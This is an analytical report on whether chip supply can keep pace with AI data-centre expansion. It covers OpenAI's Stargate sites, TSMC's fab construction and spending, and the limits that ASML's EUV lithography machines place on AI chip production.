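OpenAI's plans show the difference most clearly. Stargate, its programme with Oracle and SoftBank, began in early 2025 as a $500 billion initiative, enough for 10 gigawatts at Patel's price. That September, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* later reported that the company had reached its 10-gigawatt US goal years early. This total apparently counts contracts, since OpenAI had signed for three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Patel expects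 OpenAI to have a little over five gigawatts in use at the end of 2026, including what it rents from cloud companies.

#### Stargate's sites

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is the furthest along. In March 2026, two of its eight buildings were running Blackwell racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The other six were due by the middle of the year, which would bring the campus to about 1.2 gigawatts. Oracle and OpenAI had just dropped a separate plan to expand the site towards two gigawatts. Financing talks had failed, and power for the expansion was reportedly about a year away, by which time Rubin chips would be available. Oracle was reportedly carrying more than $100 billion of debt to fund its Stargate commitments.

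Construction is also well under way at Stargate Frontier, which Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI elsewhere in Texas. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the campus's power supplier received a permit in November for 620 gas engines totaling 2.6 gigawatts. An earlier permit for 0.7 gigawatts covered less than half of what the campus needs, so it must need more than 1.4 gigawatts. At Patel's price, it would cost at least $70 billion to build.

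The largest single site is a 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in August from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It is probably the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is providing up to $105 billion in credit support for PORTS-Pike, which helps the project borrow. That amount is the most Nvidia could have to pay under its guarantee, not money it has spent on the site.

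OpenAI's other large sites are at different stages:

- In New Mexico, a campus is under construction with chips that Oracle will own. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028.
- In Britain, OpenAI paused a project because of energy costs, and it dropped a site in Norway altogether.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* finds that OpenAI's competitors have built faster and more cheaply. OpenAI and its partners chose to build their own power plants because a grid connection can take as long as seven years in Northern Virginia, but the plants have also caused delays.

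#### Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI expects the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus to start operating in January 2028 and gives no clear date for the whole campus's completion. On that schedule, Hyperion will not add to the computing available in 2026 or 2027.

xAI, the AI company that is now part of SpaceX, has gone further on a single site. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* put its Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, more than any other AI data centre in operation. At Bernstein's price for Blackwell, a site of that size costs about $33 billion, so even the largest operating data centre was only about a third of a $100 billion build.

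Anthropic gets its computing capacity from many suppliers. According to Nvidia, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use an initial gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin systems. It also buys TPUs from Google. Patel estimates that Anthropic began 2026 with less than two gigawatts and will end it with more than five, counting the computers that Amazon and others use to serve Anthropic's models.

| Project | Announced or contracted | Financing and construction | In operation |
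|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all US sites | 10 gigawatts | Varies by site | Just over 5 gigawatts expected by the end of 2026, including any abroad |
| Abilene | 1.2 gigawatts | Six buildings unfinished in March 2026 | Two of eight buildings in March 2026 |
| Stargate Frontier | More than 1.4 gigawatts | Under construction, with a permit for 2.6 gigawatts of gas power | None reported |
| SB Energy campus (probably PORTS-Pike) | 10 gigawatts | Up to $105 billion of credit support from Nvidia | None reported |
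| Meta's Hyperion | Several phases | No clear completion date | First phase expected in January 2028 |
| xAI's Colossus 2 | About 1 gigawatt | Built | 0.95 gigawatts in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, all suppliers | Includes 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems | Mostly rented | Over 5 gigawatts expected by the end of 2026 |

Patel's figures imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will each add about three gigawatts or more during 2026. At $35 billion per gigawatt, each company will gain the use of roughly $100 billion of data centres in a year, although other companies own most of them and they are spread over many sites.

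If OpenAI filled the 10-gigawatt campus with Rubin GPUs, the campus would need about 550,000 N3 wafers, or 31% of a year's output at 150,000 wafers a month. If the build were spread over five years, it would use 6% of output each year, the same share as a $100 billion cluster built in one year.

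## How fast can new factories add capacity?

AI companies can take only a limited number of wafers from phones and PCs, so further growth depends mostly on new fabs. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build. He told investors in April that reaching full volume takes another one to two years. A fab begun at the start of 2026 would therefore open between early 2028 and early 2029, and reach full output between early 2029 and early 2031.

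Wei expected the money TSMC spends in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. The spending is meant to increase production in 2028 and 2029.

### From an empty site to full output

TSMC has to complete five steps before a new fab adds much to supply:

1. **Site.** It needs land, permits and a reliable supply of electricity. In January, TSMC had just bought a second large piece of land in Arizona and was applying for permits to build its fourth fab there. Wei said he also worried about having enough electricity in Taiwan.
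2. **Clean room.** Builders put up the fab and its clean room, a hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the wafers.
3. **Tools.** Suppliers deliver the machines, and engineers install and connect them.
4. **Qualification.** The fab processes test wafers until enough of the chips work and customers approve them.
5. **Ramp.** TSMC adds machines and starts more wafers each month until the fab is full.

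The middle steps, tool installation and qualification, will take at least a year and a half at TSMC's second Arizona fab. The building was complete by January 2026, but NOWnews reports that engineers were still installing tools in October and that volume production should begin in the third quarter of 2027.

Some fabs seem to take less time to build. In October 2026, TSMC announced another N3 fab in Tainan that would start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. This can be faster than building from nothing because TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement, and a fab beside existing ones can share their staff and suppliers.

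### What TSMC can gain sooner

Wei said TSMC would concentrate in 2026 and 2027 on getting more wafers from the fabs it already has. He said the company's own use of AI had improved fab productivity by 1 or 2%. A gain of that size on 150,000 to 180,000 N3 wafers a month would provide 18,000 to 43,000 more wafers a year. That is enough for 0.3 to 0.8 gigawatts of Rubin chips, by Patel's count of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt.

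Besides converting N5 machines to N3, TSMC plans to close two old fabs that use wafers smaller than 300 mm. It told investors in April that it would use the space to support its leading-edge products. These measures help a developer that needs chips within a year, but they add little compared with the tens of gigawatts the industry plans to add each year.

### What TSMC is spending and building

TSMC's capital spending, which pays for buildings and machines, barely changed in the first two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

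| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $66 billion in total | |
| 2023 | about $30.3 billion | |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | +47 to 56% |

The first two rows follow from the three-year and five-year totals that TSMC gave in January, when it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. It raised that budget in July and, as Focus Taiwan reported, left it unchanged in October.

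The large cloud companies are increasing their spending faster than TSMC. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. TSMC's spending equaled 10% of theirs in 2025 and will equal less than 9% in 2026.

Capacity does not grow in proportion to the budget. TSMC said that N2 costs substantially more to build than N3 per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, and that the next node, A14, will cost more still. Only 70 to 80% of the 2026 budget ($42 billion to $51 billion) is for advanced processes, and most of the rest is for older technologies and packaging.

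TSMC's board has approved much more than one year's spending. EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) adds up four approvals, the latest for $40.9 billion on 10 November. These approvals support TSMC's long-term plans, so the total is not its spending for 2026.

#### Nearly twenty projects

TSMC has nearly 20 fab and packaging projects under way. Thirteen are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad. Four of them will make N3 wafers, according to NOWnews:

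| Fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new N3 fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new N3 fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

If the four new fabs each have TSMC's standard capacity of 25,000 wafers a month, they will add 100,000 wafers a month, an increase of 56 to 67% over N3 capacity in late 2026. That would be enough for about 22 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, but the last of these fabs may not reach full capacity until 2030.

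The investment bank JPMorgan expects TSMC to expand its total capacity by 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual annual increase, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*, a Taiwanese news report. The bank expects TSMC's capital spending to reach $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028.

The estimate for 2027 fits TSMC's plans. If N2 capacity doubles from a starting level of between 80,000 and 100,000 wafers a month, and the first new fab in Tainan adds 25,000 wafers a month of N3, total capacity will grow by 105,000 to 125,000 wafers a month. Not all of this will be ready at the start of the year, and the Tainan fab will still be increasing production at the end of the year.

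AI used about 1.6 million advanced wafers in 2026, or 133,000 a month. The next table shows how fast its supply would grow if the new lines were full and other customers kept the wafers they already have:

| AI's share of the new capacity | AI wafers a month, 2026 | After the 2027 expansion | After the 2028 expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 133,000 | 192,000 (+44%) | 279,000 (+46%) |
| All | 133,000 | 250,000 (+88%) | 425,000 (+70%) |

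New capacity therefore matters much more than the one-time 9% gain in N3 wafers that AI could get from phones. If AI got half of the new capacity, its supply would grow by about 45% a year. With moderately higher prices, that would support TSMC's January forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by somewhat more than 50% a year until 2029. In July, Wei told investors that the outlook had strengthened but declined to give a new number.

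### Has TSMC's caution held AI back?

In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in his newsletter Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson blames the chip shortage on TSMC's slow investment after 2021. He points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024 while cloud companies were sharply increasing theirs. Because fabs take years to build, he argues, the lower spending caused the shortage that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta described to investors in late 2025. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that cloud companies had told him TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and that they had arranged their electricity years earlier.

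Thompson accepts that TSMC is behaving rationally. If it builds too little, it misses some profit, but if it builds too much, it has to pay for empty fabs. Cloud companies, however, lose sales whenever they cannot get enough chips. TSMC passes the risk of a wrong forecast to them by investing cautiously.

TSMC loses about $18,000 in gross profit on each N3 wafer it can't supply, assuming a price of about $27,000 and its overall gross margin of 66%. By Patel's figures, 55,000 wafers support a gigawatt of computing that rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so each missing wafer costs the owner of that computing $180,000 to $270,000 in rent every year. Most of that rent would have covered other costs, but the owner still has much more reason than TSMC to want spare capacity.

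Thompson thinks only competition can change TSMC's behaviour. If Intel or Samsung could take its customers, TSMC would invest more to keep them, and its rivals' fabs would add further capacity. He therefore urges cloud companies and chip designers to accept the risk of using another foundry.

#### What the argument leaves out

Thompson's explanation fits 2026 better than earlier years. Until the end of 2025, packaging and memory limited accelerator production more than wafers did, so building more N3 fabs in 2023 would have done little to increase accelerator output in 2025. More CoWoS lines would have helped, and TSMC could have built those sooner. Its caution therefore contributed to the shortage mainly by limiting packaging capacity. By 2026, its N3 lines were also full.

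The slump in phone and PC orders in 2023 also gave TSMC a reason to hold back, regardless of its view of AI. Spending more would have meant adding fabs while existing ones stood partly idle.

Since Thompson wrote, TSMC has raised its 2026 budget by $8 billion. The increase over 2025, which he calculated as 32%, is now 52% at the midpoint of the new range. This is still less than the 77% increase the cloud companies plan, but a fab can produce wafers for many years, so TSMC does not have to raise its spending as fast as they do.

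TSMC's statements about competition have changed too. In April, Wei said that TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand, not its rivals. In July, he said that it considered competition whenever it thought about business. By October, he had promised not to leave business for others, and TSMC said it took the in-house capacity of customers and competitors into account. Thompson would expect this change as rivals become more credible. But demand also grew during those months, and that alone would have been enough reason to invest more.

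### The cost of an empty fab

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. A foundry's largest cost is depreciation, the yearly share of what it paid for its buildings and machines, and the foundry cannot reduce that cost when orders fall.

The company's plans for Arizona show how large the risk is. In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment there, which Wei said would probably build four or more fabs, including packaging plants. That comes to as much as $25 billion each. Suppose that a fab of that price makes 25,000 N2 wafers a month, sells them for $30,000 each, and writes off its whole cost over five years:

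annual revenue at full output = 25,000 × 12 × $30,000 = $9 billion

annual depreciation = $25 billion / 5 = $5 billion

The fab would have to run at 56% of capacity to cover depreciation, before paying for staff, materials and electricity. The true threshold may be lower, because buildings last longer than machines and the new fabs may be larger than this one. Once TSMC has written off the machines for a node, its profit margin on that node is generally very high. TSMC therefore needs demand to last for years after a fab opens, so a short AI boom would not be enough.

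TSMC collects forecasts from its customers but also asks cloud companies directly about their plans, because the forecasts can count the same order twice. Wei said he believed each customer individually, yet "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." For example, Nvidia and AMD might both expect to win the same cloud company's order, and TSMC would build twice the necessary capacity if it relied on both forecasts.

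In October, Wei said TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. Exame (2026) reports that he was referring to expensive components and economic uncertainty, which were hurting consumer markets. He was not predicting weaker demand for AI chips, and Hardwareluxx's *2 und 3 nm sind die Umsatz- und Gewinnbringer* (2026) reports that he saw no sign of demand cooling. In July, he had expected it to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, although he could not rule out a dip before then.

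#### If AI developers slow down

A slowdown in 2028 would do the most damage, because many of TSMC's new fabs will be opening then. AI developers might slow down because investors stop funding them, their products earn too little, or companies or governments agree to limit the pace of development. A pause in training might reduce chip orders only slightly if use of existing models kept growing. A loss of funding would affect both training and everyday use.

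Other customers could not easily fill the gap. JPMorgan estimates that TSMC will add 292,000 wafers a month of capacity over 2027 and 2028, eight times the N3 wafers phone makers planned to use in 2026. TSMC could delay installing machines in unfinished buildings, and Wei says the schedule for the latest Arizona investment depends on the market. But TSMC would still have to pay for the fabs it had already equipped.

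TSMC has recently taken on a little more of this risk. In July, Wei said the company did not invest in its customers' customers, but in November its board approved buying up to $500 million of shares in each of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *TSMC to invest up to USD 1 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The total is less than 2% of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. The investment does not guarantee orders for any fab, and the shares would probably lose value in the same downturn that left the fabs empty.

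### Have high prices sped up construction?

Shulman expected scarcity to raise chip prices so much that companies would build fabs faster. For this to happen, prices must rise, the extra money must reach the companies that build fabs, and those companies must respond by building faster. The three main groups of suppliers have handled pricing very differently.

TSMC has kept its price increases modest. Wei said it would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, said in January that price rises over the previous few years had only covered the rising cost of machines, materials and labour. He attributed TSMC's higher profitability to fuller fabs and better productivity.

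Memory makers have let prices rise with demand. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 67.7% in the previous quarter, so its costs were 32.3 cents per dollar of revenue. To earn 86% with the same costs, it would have to charge 2.3 times as much (32.3/14).

Nvidia charges a high price for scarce chips but keeps most of the money. In 2025, only 11 cents of each dollar of its revenue went to TSMC, which would have to build more fabs.

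TSMC could raise its prices far more. N3 brought in $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If TSMC doubled the price of N3 wafers and sold the same number, it would gain about $54 billion a year, almost as much as its capital budget. The cost of a Rubin data centre would rise by only about 3%, though phone makers would find the increase much harder to absorb.

Higher prices would make new fabs more attractive, but TSMC can already afford to build them. It had $110 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, and its business brought in more cash that quarter than it spent on fabs. Its main concern is whether customers will still want the wafers in five or ten years, and very high prices during a shortage are weak evidence of that.

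TSMC's budget has nevertheless grown by about half in a year without a dramatic price rise. The company attributes the increase to its customers' forecasts and to direct requests from cloud companies for more capacity. Scarcity led to more investment, as Shulman expected, but TSMC responded mainly to orders and conversations with customers.

Construction has not become much faster. TSMC moved up the opening of its second Arizona fab from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter, a gain of a few months at most. Wei repeatedly told analysts that there were "no shortcuts". A shortage can lead TSMC to start more fabs at once, which affects supply in 2029, but it can't shorten a three-year project to one year.

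#### Do contracts work better than prices?

A long contract or an advance payment addresses TSMC's main worry more directly than a high price does, because the customer shares the loss if demand falls short. If a customer made a nonrefundable advance payment of $10 billion towards the $25 billion fab in the example above, TSMC would have only $15 billion at risk. The fab could cover TSMC's share of the depreciation by running at one-third of its capacity instead of 56%.

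Nvidia's agreement with the substrate maker Kinsus is the clearest example of a buyer's commitment that accompanied new capacity. The evidence for memory is weaker because any fab that Nvidia's contracts prompted in 2026 would probably not open before 2028.

It is hard to separate the effects of early commitments and forecasts on how many fabs TSMC builds. TSMC now works with customers at least two to three years in advance, so it may know enough about their plans to build without asking them to pay the whole cost up front.

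### Could anyone else add capacity sooner?

#### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona site is the most certain source of new advanced capacity outside Taiwan. Its first fab has been in volume production since late 2024, and Wei says the share of defective chips is almost as low as in Taiwan. Construction of the third fab has started. TSMC has said about 30% of its capacity on N2 and newer nodes will eventually be in Arizona.

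The latest $100 billion brings TSMC's planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but the company has not given a schedule for all of it. Production abroad also costs more, and TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the coming years. The Arizona fabs make the world less dependent on Taiwan, but TSMC still decides how much to build.

#### Intel and Samsung

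Thompson's remedy depends on Intel or Samsung. JPMorgan says some of TSMC's customers have begun to assess Intel and Samsung as alternatives because TSMC cannot supply enough wafers. JPMorgan still expects TSMC to stay about one generation ahead.

Samsung has large profits from memory and Intel has the backing of the US government, but both still need time to work with customers' designs. Wei says that a designer needs two to three years to make full use of a new process, and another one to two to increase production. A company that chose Intel or Samsung at the end of 2026 would therefore get large volumes sometime between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, but Thompson, who wants customers to switch, also says that it takes years.

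Designers that started earlier, such as Tesla with Samsung, could benefit sooner. Wei said in July that he welcomed Intel's packaging as an alternative, because TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting his customers' growth.

#### Terafab

Elon Musk has proposed a more ambitious alternative, a Texas chip factory project called Terafab that he is developing with Tesla and SpaceX. According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), he plans to make a test chip in May or June 2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, though he acknowledged that these dates are quite uncertain.

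Terafab's schedule leaves little more than a year between the first test chip and volume production. TSMC needs one to two years to increase output at a new fab, even with a process it already knows. Terafab would have to develop or acquire a process, recruit experienced staff and reach acceptable yields in the same period. Terafab is therefore more likely to affect supply after 2030 than in 2028.

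Terafab could contribute earlier if TSMC used its buildings. The two companies have held preliminary talks, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab involved. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that Musk wrote that TSMC might sublease part of Terafab "but nothing more than that". A sublease might satisfy both Wei and Musk. It would save TSMC some of the time needed for the site and clean room, but TSMC would still have to install its tools and qualify the fab. TSMC is also looking at its own sites in Texas.

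#### Government money

Governments in the United States, Japan and Germany support TSMC's fabs, and Wei says their help is welcome. Since TSMC already has enough cash to build, this support probably affects where it builds more than how many fabs it builds. A subsidy could matter more for a rival that has to pay for a fab before it has customers. Governments can also save time by approving permits and power connections sooner, but a new fab still needs tools, test wafers and a long production ramp.

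## What ceiling do lithography machines set?

Once a new fab is built, its owner has to fill it with machines, and only ASML makes the EUV machines. Patel expects ASML's output to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029. He calculates that the world's EUV machines could make the chips for at most about 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2030.

### How an EUV machine works

Patel divides the machine into a light source, optics and two moving stages. The source drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the tin into the right shape, and the third makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses curved mirrors instead of lenses. One stage carries the mask and the other the wafer. They move in opposite directions while the machine scans one rectangle of the wafer, then shift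 to the next.

Each layer has to line up with the one beneath it to within about 3 nm. The errors of the individual parts add up, so each stage has to be accurate to less than a nanometre, even while accelerating at what Patel says is about 9 g.

ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to make it reliable enough for mass production. A competitor would have to repeat that work and find its own suppliers. ASML gets its light source from Cymer, a San Diego company it owns, and its mirrors mainly from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Patel estimates that ASML has more than ten thousand suppliers, including its suppliers' own suppliers.

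Many of these parts are closer to handmade than mass-produced. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, so building 65 machines a year takes about 1,170 mirrors. A small flaw in the coating can ruin a mirror. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing this work, all highly specialised. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

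### Deriving the 200 gigawatts

Patel starts from his wafer counts for a gigawatt of Rubin capacity. An exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through an EUV machine. He puts the whole gigawatt at about 2 million exposures, but gives a layer count only for N3. The blog Live in the Future cites an estimate that implies about 14 for N5. The DRAM wafers would then need about five each:

| Wafers | Number | EUV layers | Exposures |
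|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| N5 | 6,000 | about 14 | 0.08 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.82 million |
| Total | | | 2.0 million |

Memory therefore accounts for about 40% of the exposures. Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

exposures per machine ≈ 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 a year

machines per gigawatt a year ≈ 2 million / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

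He rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026, and he expected ASML to add 70 that year, 80 the next and about 100 a year by 2030. That makes about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them made AI chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants to build a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

Lithography machines cost far less than the computing capacity they make possible. Patel values three and a half of them at $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of capacity they can make chips for each year costs $50 billion. An AI company would gladly pay for more machines, but ASML's suppliers need time to make the parts.

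### How many wafers an hour?

The figure of 75 wafers an hour is surprisingly low. In April, ASML (2026) told investors that it had raised the speed of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. If every machine ran at 230, Patel's ceiling would be about 635 gigawatts.

Most of the gap probably comes from the dose, the amount of light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer. Small features need a higher dose to print reliably, so the machine has to scan more slowly unless its source is brighter. Patel (2022), in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, complained that ASML often quoted speeds for a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, although fabs used higher doses, reportedly up to 60 at Samsung. Live in the Future gives a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre for the figure of 230 wafers an hour, and a speed of 160 wafers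 an hour for the previous model.

At a dose of 60, the current model would process about 115 wafers an hour and the previous one about 80, if scanning took all of the machine's time. Loading and moving the wafers takes the same time at any dose, so a higher dose would slow the machines less than these figures imply. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour therefore fits older machines working at a high dose.

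TSMC's output gives an independent check. At the volumes estimated earlier for late 2026, its N2, N3 and N5 wafers need 77 to 92 million exposures a year, or 86 to 102 million for the whole world if TSMC has 90% of the capacity. The earlier estimates also imply that the world makes 11 to 17 million DRAM wafers a year. If every one of them had five EUV layers, they would add 57 to 85 million exposures. Spread over about 300 machines:

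exposures per machine ≈ (143 to 187 million) / 300 ≈ 480,000 to 620,000 a year

That corresponds to 60 to 79 wafers an hour. The true average is probably lower, because many DRAM wafers have fewer than five EUV layers or none. Some machines are also being installed or used for research, so fully used ones must process more wafers than the average. Still, a realistic figure for the machines in use today is 75 wafers an hour rather than 230.

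### Which assumption matters most?

Each row below changes one of Patel's inputs and leaves the rest as they were:

| Change | AI capacity a year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 gigawatts |
| 115 wafers an hour | 317 gigawatts |
| 230 wafers an hour | 635 gigawatts |
| 25 EUV layers on N3 | 182 gigawatts |
| 8 EUV layers on DRAM | 163 gigawatts |
| 600 machines | 177 gigawatts |
| 850 machines | 251 gigawatts |
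| 60% of exposures for AI | 124 gigawatts |
| 25% of exposures for AI | 52 gigawatts |

The ceiling depends most on AI's share of exposures and the speed of the machines. An error of 100 machines in the count changes the result by 30 gigawatts, and five extra layers on N3 change it by 25. Patel says that not all of the machines will be used for AI, so 200 gigawatts is an upper limit under his assumptions, not a forecast. With 700 machines at 100 wafers an hour and half of the exposures for AI, the ceiling would be about 138 gigawatts.

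### What ASML plans to build

ASML's plans have already overtaken Patel's forecast of its output. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) converts this into machines:

| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 (shipped) |
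| 2026 | about 65 |
| 2027 | about 85 |
| 2028 | about 110, if ASML goes ahead with the second increase |

In March, Patel expected ASML to take until the end of the decade to reach slightly more than 100 machines a year, even if it expanded very aggressively. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that ASML does not need new clean rooms for its planned expansion, which makes the schedule more believable.

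If output stayed at 110 machines a year after 2028, chipmakers would have about 645 at the end of 2029 and 755 at the end of 2030. The average during 2030 would be 700, the same as Patel's figure. He counted machines delivered during 2030 as if they worked all year, but ASML's faster expansion roughly cancels this error.

ASML has missed a target like this before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML wanted capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. It shipped about half that many that year, but SemiAnalysis had doubted that customers would want 90. This time, ASML had received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028 by July 2026 (ASML, 2026).

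### Will EUV run out by 2028 or 2029?

Patel's forecasts of new AI capacity can be set against ASML's plans. The table uses his 75 wafers an hour, the middle of his range for the existing machines, and the average number installed during each year:

| Year | EUV machines | New AI capacity (Patel) | Machines needed for AI | Left for other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 310 | 30 gigawatts | 100 | 210 |
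| 2027 | 380 | 50 gigawatts | 170 | 210 |
| 2028 | 480 | 70 gigawatts | 240 | 240 |

On these figures, AI could grow as fast as Patel expects until 2028 without taking any EUV capacity from phones, PCs and other products. Chips take months to reach a data centre, so each year's machines in the table make chips for the following year's capacity. Allowing for a full year's delay lowers the last column to about 140 to 150 each year, but the figure still does not shrink much over time.

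After 2028, each year's 110 new EUV machines would support another 33 gigawatts of AI chips a year if all of them were used for AI chips. Yearly additions could then rise from 70 gigawatts to about 103 in 2029 and 135 in 2030, an average of nearly 40% a year. EUV machines would become the main limit around 2029 only if AI companies wanted to grow faster than that, or if makers of other chips also needed more machines. Both are quite possible. Patel forecasts that AI additions will rise by 67% in 2027.

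TSMC's expansion suggests a tighter market for EUV machines. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 292,000 wafers a month over 2027 and 2028. If each wafer has 20 EUV layers, that would require about 119 more machines running at 75 wafers an hour, or 77 running at 115. ASML plans to make about 195 in those two years, so TSMC alone would need between 40 and 60% of them. Memory makers are expanding too, and they accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026.

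ASML said in October that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) says that customers keep raising their forecasts. As with wafers and memory, such early orders probably overstate what customers will need.

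Patel is probably right that EUV machines will be scarce by 2028. There is less evidence that they will run short before fabs do, because the machines need clean rooms to operate in.

### Faster machines and upgrades

ASML can add EUV capacity without shipping more machines. Many of its upgrades are mainly software, so they raise the output of an installed machine almost at once. The increase from 220 to 230 wafers an hour raised output by about 5%. The next model, the NXE:3800F, will process 260 wafers an hour. If every machine delivered from 2028 were an NXE:3800F, the world's EUV capacity in 2030 would be about 6% higher than with the current model.

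ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should bring a larger gain in 2031, to 330 wafers an hour. A brighter source helps most at high doses, because the machine then spends most of its time scanning. Fabs can also reduce the dose by using more sensitive light-reactive coatings, which Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* lists among the main areas of research.

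#### High-NA machines

ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, have larger optics that can print finer details. NA is numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Chipmakers said at a 2026 conference that one High-NA exposure could replace three ordinary ones on some layers. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* lists the current High-NA model at 175 wafers an hour. At the advertised speeds, one High-NA exposure takes about 21 seconds per wafer, compared with 47 seconds for three ordinary exposures.

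The advantage of High-NA machines may disappear at realistic doses. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, calculated that two ordinary exposures would cost less than one High-NA exposure until about 2030. Finer detail needs a higher dose, and the dose rises so steeply that a High-NA machine has to slow down a great deal. Splitting the pattern into two coarser ones lets an ordinary machine run near its top speed. They compared costs, though, and a fab that cannot buy enough machines may care more about making fewer exposures.

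High-NA machines are also poorly suited to making accelerators. They expose only about 430 mm² at a time, half the usual area, so an 814 mm² die would need two joined exposures. Designers could instead use a larger number of smaller dies.

Chipmakers' adoption schedules limit the effect of High-NA EUV before 2030. Intel already uses it for some layers of its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung plans to use it for DRAM in 2028, but TSMC does not plan to use it until 2030 or 2031.

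### Fewer EUV layers

TSMC has already reduced the number of exposures by changing its process. Its first version of N3 had about 25 EUV layers and the cheaper N3E about 19, according to Live in the Future. A newer technique, pattern shaping, stretches features after the machine has printed them and can make a second exposure unnecessary. Removing another five layers from N3 would raise Patel's ceiling by about 16%.

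Making memory without EUV would save even more exposures. In 2023, Patel and his co-authors pointed out that Micron made the densest DRAM in the world without EUV, while Samsung had fallen behind partly because it adopted EUV too early. If DRAM makers used no EUV, each gigawatt would need 1.2 million EUV exposures instead of 2 million, and the ceiling would rise to about 350 gigawatts.

However, ASML says that the latest memory designs need more lithography, both EUV and older types, and N2 is expected to have 20 to 22 EUV layers. A ceiling based on today's layer counts may therefore be too high.

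#### Several exposures with older machines

Before EUV, fabs used deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A fab can print details too fine for one DUV exposure by dividing the pattern among several masks, as SMIC does at 7 nm.

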